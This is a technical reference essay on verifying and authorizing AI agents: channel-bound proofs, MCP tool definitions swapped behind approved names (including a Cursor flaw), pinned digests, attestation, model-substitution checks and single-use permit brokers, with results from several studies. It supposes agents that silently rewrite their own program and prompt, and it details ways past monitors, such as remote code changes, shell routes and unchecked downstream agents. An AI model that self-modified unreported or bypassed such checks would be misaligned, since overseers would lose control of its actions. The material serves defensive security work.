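A genuine proof can be used in the wrong context. A program between two agents might pass a signature from one connection to another, or a server might accept a proof made for reading documentation as permission to push code. *A Verifier-Side Acceptance Profile for Channel-Bound Agent Identity and Authorization* (Okutomi, 2026) addresses this problem. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal without the standing of an IETF standard.

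The draft uses a feature of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web connections. Both ends of a TLS connection can compute the same secret value from it, and nobody else can:

value = TLS-Exporter(connection, label, context)

The label is fixed text for this purpose. The context contains a hash of the grant, the task, the target and a random number the server chose for this attempt. The agent signs a statement containing a digest of the value, and the server checks it by computing the value from its own end of the connection. A proof fails if it is copied to another connection, where the value is different, or if it was made for another task, because the context is different.

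The server also compares the request with its own policy. It allows only

what the grant permits ∩ what local policy permits ∩ what the caller requests for this task.

If the documentation reviewer has only a read grant and asks to push, the server rejects the push, even if local policy lets other agents push. A sub-agent's grant must name the sub-agent's own key and can't exceed the parent's grant. Neither using the parent's private key nor knowing the parent's task number counts as evidence of delegation.

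The draft doesn't specify a complete message format, so two systems that follow it may not be able to communicate. Each new connection needs a new proof, and a separate protocol has to establish that a task resumed after a dropped connection is the same task. The draft also doesn't define how revoking a parent's grant reaches the children that depend on it. If a gateway ends the TLS connection before it reaches the server, the proof identifies the gateway, so the server needs further evidence about the agent.

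Okutomi also acknowledges that a parent agent may keep its child's key. A server that needs to rule this out must require attestation that the key is protected from its creator, and that attestation must be tied to both the key and the connection. Without that evidence, the server must not claim that the two agents are separate.

Copied instances remain a problem for all these methods. If someone copies an agent together with its private key, each copy can open its own connection, receive its own random number and produce a valid proof. The server won't reject these proofs as replays because they are new. Hardware that never releases the key prevents copying of the key, but two processes on the same machine may still be able to request signatures from that hardware. To accept only one of them, the server would need a current record of which instance holds the grant.

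## When a tool, model or prompt is replaced behind an approved name

At 09:35 the test runner's supplier changes the tool's code but keeps its name. A flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, shows what can go wrong when an approval depends only on the name. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found the flaw for the security company Check Point and describe it in *CVE-2025-54136*. A Cursor project can list its MCP servers in a configuration file, where each entry has a name, a command that starts the server and the command's arguments. Cursor asked the user to approve each new entry but tied the approval to the entry's name. If someone later changed the command, Cursor ran the new one without asking again.

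Developers often share this file through a repository, so anyone with write access could change a command that a colleague had already approved. The new command then ran with the colleague's permissions.

Check Point reported the flaw on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on July 29. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a prompt and can't take effect until the user approves it.

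Approval now depends on the text of the entry. A package manager can still update the program behind the command without changing that text.

### What changes and what stays the same

Every replaceable part of an agent can have this problem, but the evidence that would reveal a change differs from part to part.

| Component | What someone replaces | What stays the same | Evidence of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
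| Tool description | The text and input format that the model reads | The tool's name and often its code | A digest of the definition |
| Code of a local tool | The program or package on the user's machine | The name, description and start command | A digest of the installed files |
| Behavior of a remote server | The code on the supplier's machine | The name, address, description and login | Attestation from the supplier's machine |
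| Model | The weights that produce the answers | The harness, prompt, tools and perhaps the model's name | Attestation that covers the weights, or in part a repeat run |
| System prompt | The agent's standing instructions | The model, tools and credential | A digest of the prompt the harness sends |

MCP tools can be local or remote. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) explains that the agent's host application starts a local server as a subprocess, inside its own trust boundary, while a remote server is a separate network service. The maintainer can therefore hash the files of a local test runner, but sees only what the supplier chooses to send from a remote one.

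### What MCP requires when a definition changes

According to the project's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the current version of MCP, dated July 28, 2026, now lets agents cache a server's list of tools, and servers send notices of changes only to agents that ask for them.

The Model Context Protocol draft page on tools says that a server that supports change notices "should" send one when its list of tools changes, but only to clients that have subscribed to this kind of notice. A client is the part of the agent that communicates with the server. In internet standards, "should" marks a recommendation that allows exceptions.

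A client that doesn't subscribe has to fetch the list again to discover a change. Every tool list must now come with a lifetime, a hint about how long the client may reuse it, according to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes. McCaffrey, who proposed these lifetimes, wanted clients to rely less on notices. If the maintainer's client fetches a list with a ten-minute lifetime at 09:30 and a description changes at 09:35, the client may not discover the change until 09:40.

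The draft page doesn't require a client that fetches the new list to compare a new definition with the approved one or ask the user again. It recommends that applications show users which tools are exposed to the model and ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. In the draft, a tool definition includes a name, a description and the formats of inputs and outputs, but no version, digest or signature. A client can still compute its own digest of the definition and decide what to do when the definition changes.

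The July version makes such a comparison easier. A server's list no longer varies between connections, and servers should return the tools in a fixed order. The list may still depend on the caller's permissions, so a client should compare only lists fetched with the same permissions. Otherwise, a login with fewer permissions could look like a change to the tools.

### Pinned digests

The simplest defense is to pin a component. The maintainer stores the digest of the approved version, and the harness blocks any version with a different digest until somebody approves it. For a local tool, the digest should cover the installed package and the libraries it loads. A version number is a weaker pin if the supplier can publish different code under the same number.

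*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers. Of these, 73% instructed users to run code directly from a GitHub address without verifying its integrity. A user who follows such a guide approves an address, but the code there can change.

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, mentions an MCP package called postmark-mcp that had 15 clean releases before a later one added code that secretly sent emails elsewhere. Kodathala takes this from a company blog, so it is second-hand. If the account is right, a rule that accepted every new release of the package would have let the harmful one through. The maintainer's transition envelope could contain such a rule, "new version of the test runner from the same supplier". A pinned digest would have kept the last approved release in use, at least until somebody reviewed the next one.

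Pinning also gives others time to find a problem. Kodathala cites the same company for a case in which altered builds of LiteLLM, a library for calling AI models, were available for three hours and were downloaded about 47,000 times. A user who had pinned an earlier build would not have switched to an altered one automatically. But pinning does not protect someone who installs and pins the harmful version. It can also keep a flawed version in use after the supplier has released a fix.

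### Signed and versioned definitions

A digest can reveal that a definition changed, but it doesn't identify who changed it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to MCP in which the provider signs each tool definition. The signed part includes the tool's description, input and output formats, version and required permissions. When a client receives a definition, it follows these steps:

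1. It verifies the provider's signature and rejects the tool if verification fails.
2. If the user has never approved the tool, it asks for approval.
3. If the version is newer than the approved one, it asks again.
4. If the version is the same but the digest of the contents has changed, it logs possible tampering and asks again.
5. If the version is older, it follows a local policy, which may allow, warn about or block the tool.

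The client then stores the version, digest and permissions for the next comparison.

The signature prevents a stranger from publishing a tool under the provider's name, but it doesn't stop the provider from signing and publishing a harmful update. Against such an update, protection depends on the new approval prompt and on whether the user notices the problem. The rule for older versions also needs care, because in Bhatt and colleagues' simplified code, a client whose policy allows an older version stores it as the approved one without asking the user. The user could then be back on a validly signed version with a known flaw.

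Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a wallpaper tool that a user has approved. Its provider changes the code so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads what it finds, but leaves the version at 1.0. ETDI requires a new version for any change in what a tool does, but it relies on the provider to declare the change. If the provider leaves the definition unchanged, the signature verifies, the digest matches and the client doesn't prompt the user to approve the tool again.

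A definition can catch some of these changes by including a digest of the tool's API contract, a document that specifies which requests a service accepts and what form its replies take. The digest would change if the tool gained an input field, but not if only the code behind the existing fields changed. ETDI's permissions may help more. If the wallpaper tool has permission only to use the internet and change the wallpaper, and something outside the tool enforces those limits, the tool's new code still can't read the documents. Bhatt and colleagues published demonstration code but report no measurements of how well ETDI stops attacks or how often it interrupts users.

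### Why a digest of the description misses a change in behavior

None of these checks can detect a change to a remote tool's code if its description stays the same. Suppose the remote test runner's description is "Runs the project's tests and returns the results", and the client stores a hash of it. At 09:35 the supplier replaces the tool's code but leaves the description alone. When the client hashes the description again, it gets the same value. A stronger hash function would not help, because the client doesn't hash the code.

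The client could test the tool instead. It could send a project with one failing test and check that the result includes the failure. This would catch new code that reports every test as passed, unless the supplier's server recognizes the trial project and treats it differently. But suppose the new code returns the correct results and also keeps a copy of the project. Then

g(x) = f(x) for every project x,

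and no comparison of answers can distinguish the two. The only difference is on the supplier's machine, so the evidence must come from there. If the supplier can't provide it, the maintainer can send less of the project or run the tests locally.

A digest of the description can also raise a false alarm, because H(d) changes when the supplier corrects a spelling mistake, even if the code is the same. But a client can't safely ignore all small edits, because the model uses the description to decide when and how to call the tool. Adding "always run this before pushing", for example, can change what the agent does without changing any code.

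### Certificates for tool servers

Maloyan and Namiot describe a related weakness in an early version of MCP, from December 2024. In that version, a server declares its own capabilities and the client cannot verify them. A server could at first declare only that it provides data, and later request text generation from the client's model.

The AttestMCP extension requires each server to have a certificate from an authority such as the company behind the host application. The certificate contains the server's name, its types of capability and an expiry date. The server then authenticates each message with a code computed from the message's contents, a timestamp and a random number, so nobody can alter the message or replay it later. If a server were certified only for data, the client could reject its request to use the model.

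The certificate has no digest of the server's code or tool definitions, so despite the name, it isn't attestation in the sense used so far. "Tools" is one of its capability types, so a server with that capability can change what its tools do. The paper's example certificate is valid for 365 days. Maloyan and Namiot propose that the authority revoke a compromised server's certificate within four hours of a report, but somebody has to discover the compromise first. They acknowledge that AttestMCP doesn't stop a server with valid credentials from sending malicious content.

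In its developers' tests, AttestMCP reduced the share of successful attacks from 52.8% to 12.4% across 847 scenarios, using five MCP servers and three older models, including GPT-4o. The reduction is large, but it doesn't measure how well AttestMCP detects a replaced tool, because the scenarios mainly test whether hostile text can steer the agent. AttestMCP counters this by labeling where a request came from and asking the user before data from one server reaches another. The biggest reductions came in attacks that crossed between servers and attacks in which the server prompted the model. MCP's July 2026 version has since deprecated the feature used in the second group.

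*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), another proposed extension, separates approval of a server from approval of its tools. A server can publish an attestation document, which the host verifies before connecting. The host should also keep a list of permitted tools for each server and must refuse a call to any other tool before sending anything over the network. If the supplier of the test runner added a deployment tool at 09:35, the host would refuse calls to it. A list of names alone would still allow the changed test runner, so each entry also needs a digest, though digests have limits when the code is remote.

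### Which model is answering

A model can change while everything around it stays the same. The operator may switch to a cheaper model, or a company hosting the model may update it under the same name. An identity for the surrounding software won't reveal the change. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that SPIFFE identifies the running machine or container, but not the model's weights.

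If the maintainer runs the model locally, the simplest check is a digest of the weights file. Anyone else who wants to check needs evidence that the machine loaded that file, which hardware attestation can provide. The attestation must cover the processor that runs the model. Forough and colleagues note that protected environments on an ordinary processor can use a graphics processor, where large models usually run, but can't protect the data in the graphics processor's memory. Nvidia's H100 can extend the protection to that memory. The verifier also has to know which digest belongs to the approved model, since a genuine report about unknown weights doesn't show whether the approved model is running.

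Only the company can produce this evidence for a model behind its API. A customer can check that the model name in each reply matches the approved name, but that would miss new weights under the old name.

Another method is replay, which *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* uses to detect model substitution. The verifier repeats the run on the approved model and compares the outputs, so it needs access to that model and an extra run for every checked answer. Outputs can vary slightly between runs of the same model, so the verifier has to decide how much difference to accept. If it accepts too much, a similar model may pass. The agent may also act on the original output before the comparison is finished, unless the system holds the action until then.

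Ramil and colleagues suggest a behavioral fingerprint, which compares an agent's performance over time with what its declared model should achieve. The method doesn't depend on special hardware or on the honesty of whoever issued the identity. But performance can also shift because the agent is working on harder tasks. A replacement that behaves normally except in rare cases might also match the fingerprint until one of those cases occurs.

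### What the Agent Trust Infrastructure tests measured

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested checks on all three components. Their system is for agents that work across organizations. Each organization issues identities to its own agents and approves a model, a set of tools and a system prompt for each agent. Just before the call to the model, a monitor compares the running agent's components with the approved ones and refuses the request if any differ.

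Nguyen and Husain simulated a group of universities whose agents handle student records. In one attack, they replaced the approved model with GPT-3.5 Turbo. In another, they replaced the web-search tool with a version that returned false content and an instruction to leak data. In a third, they added a hidden instruction to the system prompt. They ran five wordings of each attack three times on each of five agent models, for 75 trials per attack in each configuration. Five judge models then voted on whether the attack had been stopped.

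| What changed | Stopped with no defense | Stopped with identity and certificate checks | Stopped with the component check added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Tool | 79% | 81% | 100% |
| System prompt | 27% | 27%, assumed | 100% |

The identity and certificate checks didn't help because the agent's key and certificate stayed the same. So Nguyen and Husain didn't run the prompt attack in that configuration and used the baseline value instead. Errors reduced the prompt attack's baseline to 67 trials.

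The figures without a component check measure how often the agents' models refused to cooperate. The models often refused the replaced tool's plainly harmful instruction. The substitute model did its normal job, so they had nothing suspicious to refuse, and nothing stopped the substitution in any trial. A behavioral fingerprint might also miss a substitute that behaves normally, although the study didn't test one.

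A working monitor was bound to score 100% on these attacks, because each one changed a value that the monitor was programmed to compare. The results show that the checks work as intended and don't depend on how the agent's model reacts, but they don't measure how well the checks resist an attacker who tries to evade them.

The tool check compares only the tool's module and function name, the labels programmers give to a piece of code, and not a digest of the code itself. By that description, it would catch a different function in the tool's place but miss new code inside a function with the same name, a gap close to the flaw in Cursor. The model check has a similar limit. The weights of GPT-4o mini, one of the tested models, aren't public, so a monitor on the customer's side has to rely on the model's name.

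The test was also simulated in code, with all the organizations, their agents and the monitor running in one process. Nguyen and Husain didn't measure program files, containers or the host machine, and the checks were simple comparisons instead of signed reports. Someone who controlled the process could have altered the monitor along with the agent. The monitor also checked only the first agent that a request reached. If that agent passed the request to another office or organization, nothing checked the next agent's model, tools or prompt, so an altered agent could have handled the request.

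Nguyen and Husain separately released a software package that goes further by letting an agent's request to another organization include a signed report of the agent's current model, tools and prompt. The receiving organization compares this report with the approved values. The machine that runs the agent writes the report, so a compromised machine could falsify it. The published results come from the simulation, not the package.

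None of these checks targets prompt injection. The system stopped 51% of those attacks with no defense and 52% with every check on.

### The cost of strict matching

Strict matching also cancels approvals when updates are harmless. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* estimates about 520 updates a year. If the maintainer had to approve each one and only one were hostile, about 519 of the prompts would be for harmless updates. A maintainer who has accepted hundreds of these may well accept the hostile one without reading it.

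Papers on tool definitions mention this problem but don't measure it. Bhatt and colleagues list repeated approval among the usability challenges of ETDI. Maloyan and Namiot assume in their tests that users read every prompt carefully, and they warn that habitual clicking could make AttestMCP less effective in practice. In the ATI tests, ordinary tasks succeeded 92% of the time with the checks and 91% without them. But these tasks didn't include legitimate updates to a model, tool or prompt, so the result doesn't show how much work a strict match would interrupt.

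Maloyan and Namiot do measure the cost of a different restriction, on data that passes from one tool server to another:

| Restriction | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Ask the user each time | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Block all such transfers | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Asking the user roughly halved the attacks and lowered the task completion rate by about seven percentage points. Blocking everything stopped far more attacks but also prevented about a third of the work agents had completed before. These prompts concerned individual data transfers, so the numbers don't apply directly to updates. They do show that even careful users can't match the security of a strict block by reviewing requests.

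A system can avoid some approval prompts without weakening the check. If it converts a configuration file to a standard format before hashing it, extra spaces between fields won't trigger a prompt. It must keep spaces inside a command, because they can change what the command does. A prompt can also show what changed, so the user can tell a corrected spelling mistake from a new permission. A list of code changes helps only someone who can judge them, so an organization might have one reviewer approve each release for everyone.

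Some components also warrant stricter matching than others. The system prompt, the approved model and the commands that start local tools should rarely change during a session, so requiring an exact match on them would cause few interruptions. Local tools change more often. The maintainer could keep using the pinned versions and review updates in batches, handling urgent security fixes separately. For the remote test runner, requiring an exact match on the description would make the maintainer approve every change of wording and would still miss the new code at 09:35. Limiting which files the test runner receives would protect the maintainer more.

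## Checking authority again at each use

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed complete mediation, which means checking every access to every object, among their principles for secure systems. The repository server in the example checks the credential and the branch at every push, which seems to satisfy this principle, but the credential only contains what somebody concluded at 09:00. To determine whether the agent still has permission at 09:55, the server needs current information, and the relevant facts must not change between the check and the push.

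The second requirement is harder to meet because often a gateway decides whether to allow a call and a separate program then carries it out. Suppose the gateway approves a push at 09:49:59 and the other program sends it two seconds later. In those two seconds, the maintainer may revoke the permission, the agent may update itself, or someone may substitute a different request, so the push can go wrong even though the gateway checked every access.

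### Why the check and the action must be one step

A single-use permit is a signed approval for one particular action. It prevents repeats only if the system accurately records which permits have been used. Suppose a permit allows one push, and a program pushes before marking the permit as used. If the program crashes between the two steps, the permit still looks unused after a restart, and the program may push again. If the program marks the permit first, a crash between the steps leaves the permit used but the push not done. Two programs that check the same permit at the same moment may also both find it unused and both push.

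A database transaction avoids these problems because either all of its changes take effect or none do, and two transactions can't both use the same permit. One transaction should therefore check the permit, mark it as used and perform the action. This works if the broker controls whatever the action changes. But the repository server is on another machine with its own records, so it would have to redeem the permit itself. It would confirm that the permit is still valid and mark it as used in a single step, and then carry out the push.

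The action must also be idempotent, which means that doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. The server can then safely finish the job after a crash. Setting a branch to a particular commit is idempotent, but sending an email is idempotent only if the mail service recognizes the second request as a repeat.

In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) accept either a shared transaction or redemption by the recipient. They explicitly rule out a check in one process followed by a call to an unconnected program.

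### A permit tied to the current state

Zhu and Wang study what an agent acquires while it works, such as a cloud computer, an account or a credential. A valid purchase can grant more authority than the buyer expected. In one of their examples, a task is allowed to spend 20 dollars on an isolated computer with read-only access. The payment and the receipt are correct, but the provider delivers an administrator credential. Their broker quarantines anything new, queries the provider to find out what it can actually do, and activates it only if the policy allows. The agent receives a handle that works only through the broker, not the credential itself.

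Suppose the maintainer's agent obtained its push credential this way at 09:05. When it wants to push, the broker first prepares a permit:

1. It finds the active record behind the handle and checks that every grant from which the credential derives is still current.
2. It works out the actual effect of the request: who acts and for whom, what changes, which data are involved, for what purpose, and under which conditions and time limits.
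3. It checks this effect against what the credential allows, and checks the policy for everything that agents under the same maintainer hold together.
4. It signs a single-use permit that names the effect, the handle, the active record and the current version numbers of the policy, identities and other records. Zhu and Wang call these version numbers "epochs".

When the push is about to take effect, the broker opens a transaction:

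5. It repeats the first three steps with current information.
6. It compares the results with the permit and aborts if anything differs.
7. It checks that the permit hasn't expired and that nobody has already spent it.
8. It marks the permit as spent and makes the push take effect together.

Let b(s) be the facts that the permit names, computed from the system's state s. If s₁ is the state when the broker issues the permit and s₂ the state when the push takes effect, the comparison in step 6 requires

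b(s₂) = b(s₁).

The system records used permits by logical operation rather than by permit number, so an agent can't push a second time by requesting a new permit for the same operation or by retrying under a new request number.

### What happens if the agent changes after the permit

Suppose the broker issues a permit at 09:49:59, the agent updates itself at 09:50:00, and the broker reaches the push at 09:50:01. If the update program reports the change, the broker raises the agent's identity epoch, perhaps from 6 to 7. The permit still records epoch 6, so the push aborts. The agent can't simply request another permit, because raising the epoch also disables its old handle.

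If the agent rewrites its files without telling anyone, the epoch stays at 6. The handle, credential and effect also stay the same, so all the facts match and the push goes through. The design rechecks records about the agent but doesn't measure the agent itself. It does limit the damage, because the changed agent still has no credential of its own and can make only the pushes the maintainer's policy allows.

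Strict comparison can also stop harmless actions. The permit includes a revision number that increases whenever the broker activates something new under the same maintainer's authority. If the documentation reviewer received a credential at 09:50:00, the main agent's push would abort and need a new permit, even though nothing about the push had changed. This could happen often when a maintainer has many busy agents.

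Zhu and Wang prove eight safety properties, including that every effect the broker accepts had a valid permit and a current chain of grants. The proofs rest on eleven assumptions, including that every protected action passes through the broker, that the records are accurate, and that the permit and the action share one step.

Zhu and Wang also ran 60 scripted cases, in which the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In ten of the unsafe cases, something changed after an action was permitted but before it took effect. Five changed an epoch or revision number, and five changed a detail such as the recipient or target. The system stopped all ten actions before they took effect. However, the "effects" were entries in a local log, and they wrote both the cases and the system.

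Their tests with Docker, a program that runs software in containers, had real effects. One test used tool calls sent by parts of the Codex and Gemini command-line programs, with no model choosing the calls. Both harmless sequences finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones produced an unauthorized request to start a container. Here the broker did check the resource afresh, inspecting each container again just before starting it, and it caught changes to the container's settings. But Docker keeps its own records and couldn't be part of the transaction. The broker used up the permit and then sent the start command, which leaves a smaller form of the gap the design is meant to close.

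### AID-Guard's three checkpoints

Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, start from a user who approves one reimbursement email with a fixed recipient and attachment. A compromised agent might change the recipient after the approval, or the mail service might send the email but lose the reply, so that a retry sends it twice. AID-Guard checks the request at three points before it goes out:

| Checkpoint | What it does | What it prevents |
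|---|---|---|
| H1 | Ties the evaluated request to one transaction and the agent's current session | One evaluation starting several transactions |
| H2 | Uses up the user's confirmation if the policy requires one, reserves one use and issues a single-use token | One confirmation producing several tokens |
| H3 | Lets the component that holds the service's credential claim the token once | Two programs using the same token |

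A request must pass every checkpoint, and each one looks up the current policy, delegation and session again. A final check, D2, happens when the request is sent. It ensures that the service receives exactly the approved request. If the approval depends on something that can change, D2 also ensures that the service enforces a condition on it. In the maintainer's case, the condition could be that the branch still points to the commit the agent tested. If a colleague had pushed to the branch in the meantime, the service would then reject the agent's push.

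AID-Guard treats the agent as hostile from the start. The agent may propose actions, but it can't supply its own identity, risk rating or permissions, because trusted services look these up in registered records. Like Zhu and Wang's broker, these services don't measure the agent's program or prompt again, so if the agent rewrote itself at 09:50 and kept its session key, a push on the approved list would still go through. Tong and colleagues note that production use would require attestation of the processes and network routes involved.

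Each of the 13 live tests changed one detail, such as the credential or the session. None of the changes led to an unauthorized effect, though two altered evidence after a legitimate action and so tested only whether the verifier would detect the change. The tests that removed parts of AID-Guard are more informative. Without the check at the moment of sending, substituted requests took effect. Removing single-use tokens caused no extra effects, because the service's own protection against duplicates still caught the repeats. The experiments therefore provide better evidence for the check at sending than for the tokens.

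Tong and colleagues also took 44 attacks from AgentDojo and submitted them directly, as an attacker in full control of the agent could. All 44 succeeded without protection. AID-Guard blocked all of them and allowed all 44 matching legitimate requests. The list of approved actions came from the benchmark's reference solutions, so the test shows that AID-Guard can enforce a correct list, but a real user would first have to write one.

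### Overlapping limits in Agent libOS

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a runtime that gives agents services much like those of an operating system. It's meant for agents that load new skills, write their own tools and start other agents. An operation goes ahead only if it passes every one of these tests:

live process ∧ capability ∧ task ceiling ∧ policy or human approval ∧ budget ∧ approved route

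A capability defines what the process may do to a particular resource, and the task ceiling limits what the current task may involve. If the maintainer's agent had capabilities for pushing and for buying services, but the ceiling allowed only pushes, it couldn't buy anything. An action must pass every check, so a person's approval doesn't replace a missing capability, and money left in the budget doesn't authorize a purchase.

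Zhang's main rule is that an agent may change what it can request without changing what it is permitted to do. If the agent writes a tool at 09:50 that requests a push to a second branch, the runtime will refuse the push. A changed agent therefore can't gain authority, but it keeps the authority it had before, even if the maintainer never accepted the change. This makes Agent libOS's rule weaker than the condition at the start of this reference, which requires the grantor to accept any successor.

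Just before it contacts an outside service, the runtime checks the permissions and the registered destination again. For an MCP server, it compares the registered description's digest and version with the ones it used earlier, so it would miss new code if the description stayed the same. The runtime's Git check is stronger because it measures the repository itself again, though not the agent. To change the repository, an agent must present a token computed from an earlier reading of the branches, settings and working files. The runtime locks the repository and compares the token with the current state immediately before the change. If the test runner has altered a file since that reading, the operation stops.

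In scripted tests without a model, Agent libOS completed all 33 tasks. There were 119 opportunities for unauthorized effects and 119 for wrongful refusals, and neither occurred. Zhang acknowledges that the tested version has an exception to the rule that every outside call passes all the checks. Another 42 runs used a real model in a single configuration. In 12 of these, the agent worked through longer tasks, such as maintenance and research, and all 12 were safe and successful. The other 30 compared two ways of showing tools to the model, so they add little evidence about authorization.

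### What a fresh measurement would add

| Design | Checked again at each use | Agent's components measured again? | Unreported self-update at 09:50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Wang's permits | Chain of grants, policy, version numbers, exact effect | No | Permitted pushes still succeed |
| AID-Guard | Session, token, exact request, state of the service | No | Approved pushes still succeed |
| Agent libOS | Capability, task ceiling, budget, destination, state of the repository | No | Pushes within the old limits still succeed |

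To catch an unreported change, the broker would need a new measurement from something outside the agent's control. It could add a digest of the agent's program, prompt and local tools to the facts in the permit, and have the measurer recompute the digest just before the push takes effect. After the unreported update at 09:50, the two digests would differ and the push would abort.

Nguyen and Husain's monitor runs before the call to the model, so it would miss a change made while the model is working. Measuring the agent at the push itself would eliminate most of that gap. Eliminating all of it would require that the agent couldn't change between the measurement and the push, for instance because the measurer had paused it.

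Hashing takes little compute, but trustworthy evidence of what is running is harder to get, since a file on disk can differ from the program in memory. For an agent limited to one branch and a small budget, a maintainer may reasonably decide that a strict broker is enough. The case for measuring again is stronger when the permitted actions could themselves do serious harm.

### Paths around the broker

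All of these guarantees fail if the agent can reach the service by a route that bypasses the checks. Tong and colleagues listed 39 possible routes in their test system, including credentials, network addresses and background processes. They found that 20 were in use and protected and that the other 19 didn't exist. For comparison, they gave a separate process the service's credential, and it made the same change without passing any of the checks. AID-Guard can test only the routes on its list, so it will miss any that the operator forgot to include.

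A coding agent is most likely to bypass these checks through a shell. Zhu and Wang exclude general shell commands and direct network access from their guarantee, and Zhang warns that a separately authorized program could run Git with the user's own rights. Keeping the credential inside the broker helps, because a command that contacts the repository server directly then lacks the credential to log in. The agent also needs a sandbox that blocks its access to the user's other credentials. Without one, Commey's broker stopped none of the direct attacks.

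The broker is also a single point of failure. If AID-Guard loses its record of current permissions, it refuses further actions, which is safe but stops legitimate work. If an attacker controls the broker, none of the three designs offers much protection, because each relies on the broker or runtime being trustworthy.

An ordinary crash is easier to handle. Zhu and Wang interrupted their broker at 15 points while it was activating a resource and at five while it was committing an effect. After each restart, the broker rebuilt its state from disk, and it never activated a resource twice or accepted an effect twice. The test used one machine and a simulated provider, and it didn't cover hardware failures.

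### Lost replies and repeated actions

When a reply is lost, the broker can't determine whether the action happened. For example, the maintainer's agent might buy a service for 40 units and lose the connection before the receipt arrives. If the broker treats the purchase as failed and issues a new permit, the agent may pay 80 units for something it needed only once.

AID-Guard keeps the original permission reserved until it has confirmed the outcome. It first queries the service. If the purchase went through, AID-Guard records the result and doesn't send the request again. If the purchase didn't go through, AID-Guard frees the permission or passes it to one replacement request only after the service guarantees that the delayed request can never take effect. Tong and colleagues call this guarantee a delivery fence.

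For this to work, the service must give each request a lasting identifier, be able to cancel a request for good, report reliably whether the request took effect, and keep that information long enough. Tong and colleagues tested these conditions on the payment service Stripe, in its test mode, where no money moves. In 30 trials, they sent a confirmation and a cancellation at the same time. The cancellation won every time and no payment went through, so the trials don't show what happens when the confirmation wins. In ten more trials, they crashed their own system after Stripe had canceled a payment but before their system had recorded the cancellation. The system checked the outcome with Stripe before allowing a replacement, and no duplicates occurred.

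With Resend, an email service, each of ten canceled emails got exactly one replacement. Resend keeps request identifiers for only 24 hours, so the protection against duplicates ends then.

Agent libOS is more cautious. If a crash leaves an action's outcome unclear, it marks the action as unknown and never repeats it automatically. It may look for a receipt if its connection to the service supports this, but it doesn't treat the lack of one as evidence that nothing happened. This avoids duplicates but leaves some cases for a person to resolve.

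### Services that can't take part

Many services can't redeem a permit or join a transaction. Zhu and Wang exclude these services from their guarantee unless a gateway in front of the service can enforce the permit. AID-Guard still sends such a service a request after the final check, but if the reply is lost, the permission stays used up and AID-Guard allows neither a retry nor a replacement.

Revocation is similarly limited when AID-Guard uses a service with separate records, because the permission only has to be valid when AID-Guard saves the outgoing request, which happens before the service acts on it. If AID-Guard saves the push at 09:49:59 and the maintainer revokes the permission at 09:50:00, the push can still arrive. AID-Guard can block later requests, but it can't recall that one. For an action that nobody can undo, the maintainer would need a service that checks the permission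 itself just before acting.

### Delay and lost work

The measured delays differ by a factor of thousands, mainly because the experiments include different things.

| Measurement | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Wang: preparing a permit | 0.27 milliseconds (median) | In memory, without disk or network |
| Zhu and Wang: checking and spending it | 0.29 milliseconds (median) | The same |
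| AID-Guard: complete protected action | 6.85 seconds (median) | Local prototype, including disk writes |
| The same action without AID-Guard | 2.92 seconds (median) | The same machine and simulated service |
| AID-Guard: recovery after a lost reply | 10.0 seconds (average) | Local prototype |
| AID-Guard: recovery when nothing had happened | 14.5 seconds (average) | Local prototype |

AID-Guard adds about 3.9 seconds to each action. An agent that makes 20 calls a minute would make fewer than nine if every call had this delay. Tong and colleagues attribute most of the delay to repeated checks and to saving each step to disk, and they haven't optimized the prototype. A maintainer could use the full procedure only for pushes and purchases and let the agent read files without it. That would depart from complete mediation unless a faster check covered the reads.

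Tong and colleagues measured throughput only for the database that stores the permissions. It handled 1,694 operations a second with one program writing to it, but only 1,373 with eight, because the programs had to wait for each other. The slowest 1% of operations took at least 0.7 milliseconds with one program and about 105 milliseconds with eight. A complete AID-Guard service would handle far fewer requests a second, since each request involves several such operations and much other work.

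Failed tasks may be a bigger problem than delay. With AID-Guard's strictest setting, which approves exact actions for one use each, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 of 48 harmless AgentDojo tasks, compared with 41 without protection. Qwen3 Max's total fell from 42 to 25. Most of the additional failures occurred when the agent called an approved function with arguments slightly different from the approved ones.

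In return, AID-Guard reduced harmful actions from one to zero in 144 attack runs for DeepSeek and from seven to zero for Qwen. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions, also reduced harmful actions to zero with DeepSeek, and the agent still completed 41 harmless tasks. But Spotlighting works only if the model cooperates. When Tong and colleagues told Qwen to carry out the 44 attack sequences, 29 succeeded against Spotlighting and none against AID-Guard.

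They then tried a looser setting that accepted some variation in the arguments and allowed each approved action three times. DeepSeek completed 22 tasks, up from 12 in a new run of the strict setting, and Qwen completed 26, up from 17. No attack succeeded under either setting. The models' answers vary from run to run, so part of the difference may be chance. An agent that may buy the same service three times can also spend three times as much, so a maintainer who allows such reuse for searches may not want to allow it for purchases.

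## Passing authority to an updated, forked or restored agent

At 09:50 the maintainer's agent replaces its own program file and system prompt. Suppose the maintainer notices immediately and likes the new version. The grant was based on the old version, so somebody has to decide whether the new one may read the repository, push to the branch and spend the rest of the 100 units.

The strictest rule cancels the grant whenever any part of the agent changes. This is safe, but it interrupts harmless updates and can discourage useful ones. For example, an operator has a reason to delay a security fix because installing it would cancel the agent's permissions.

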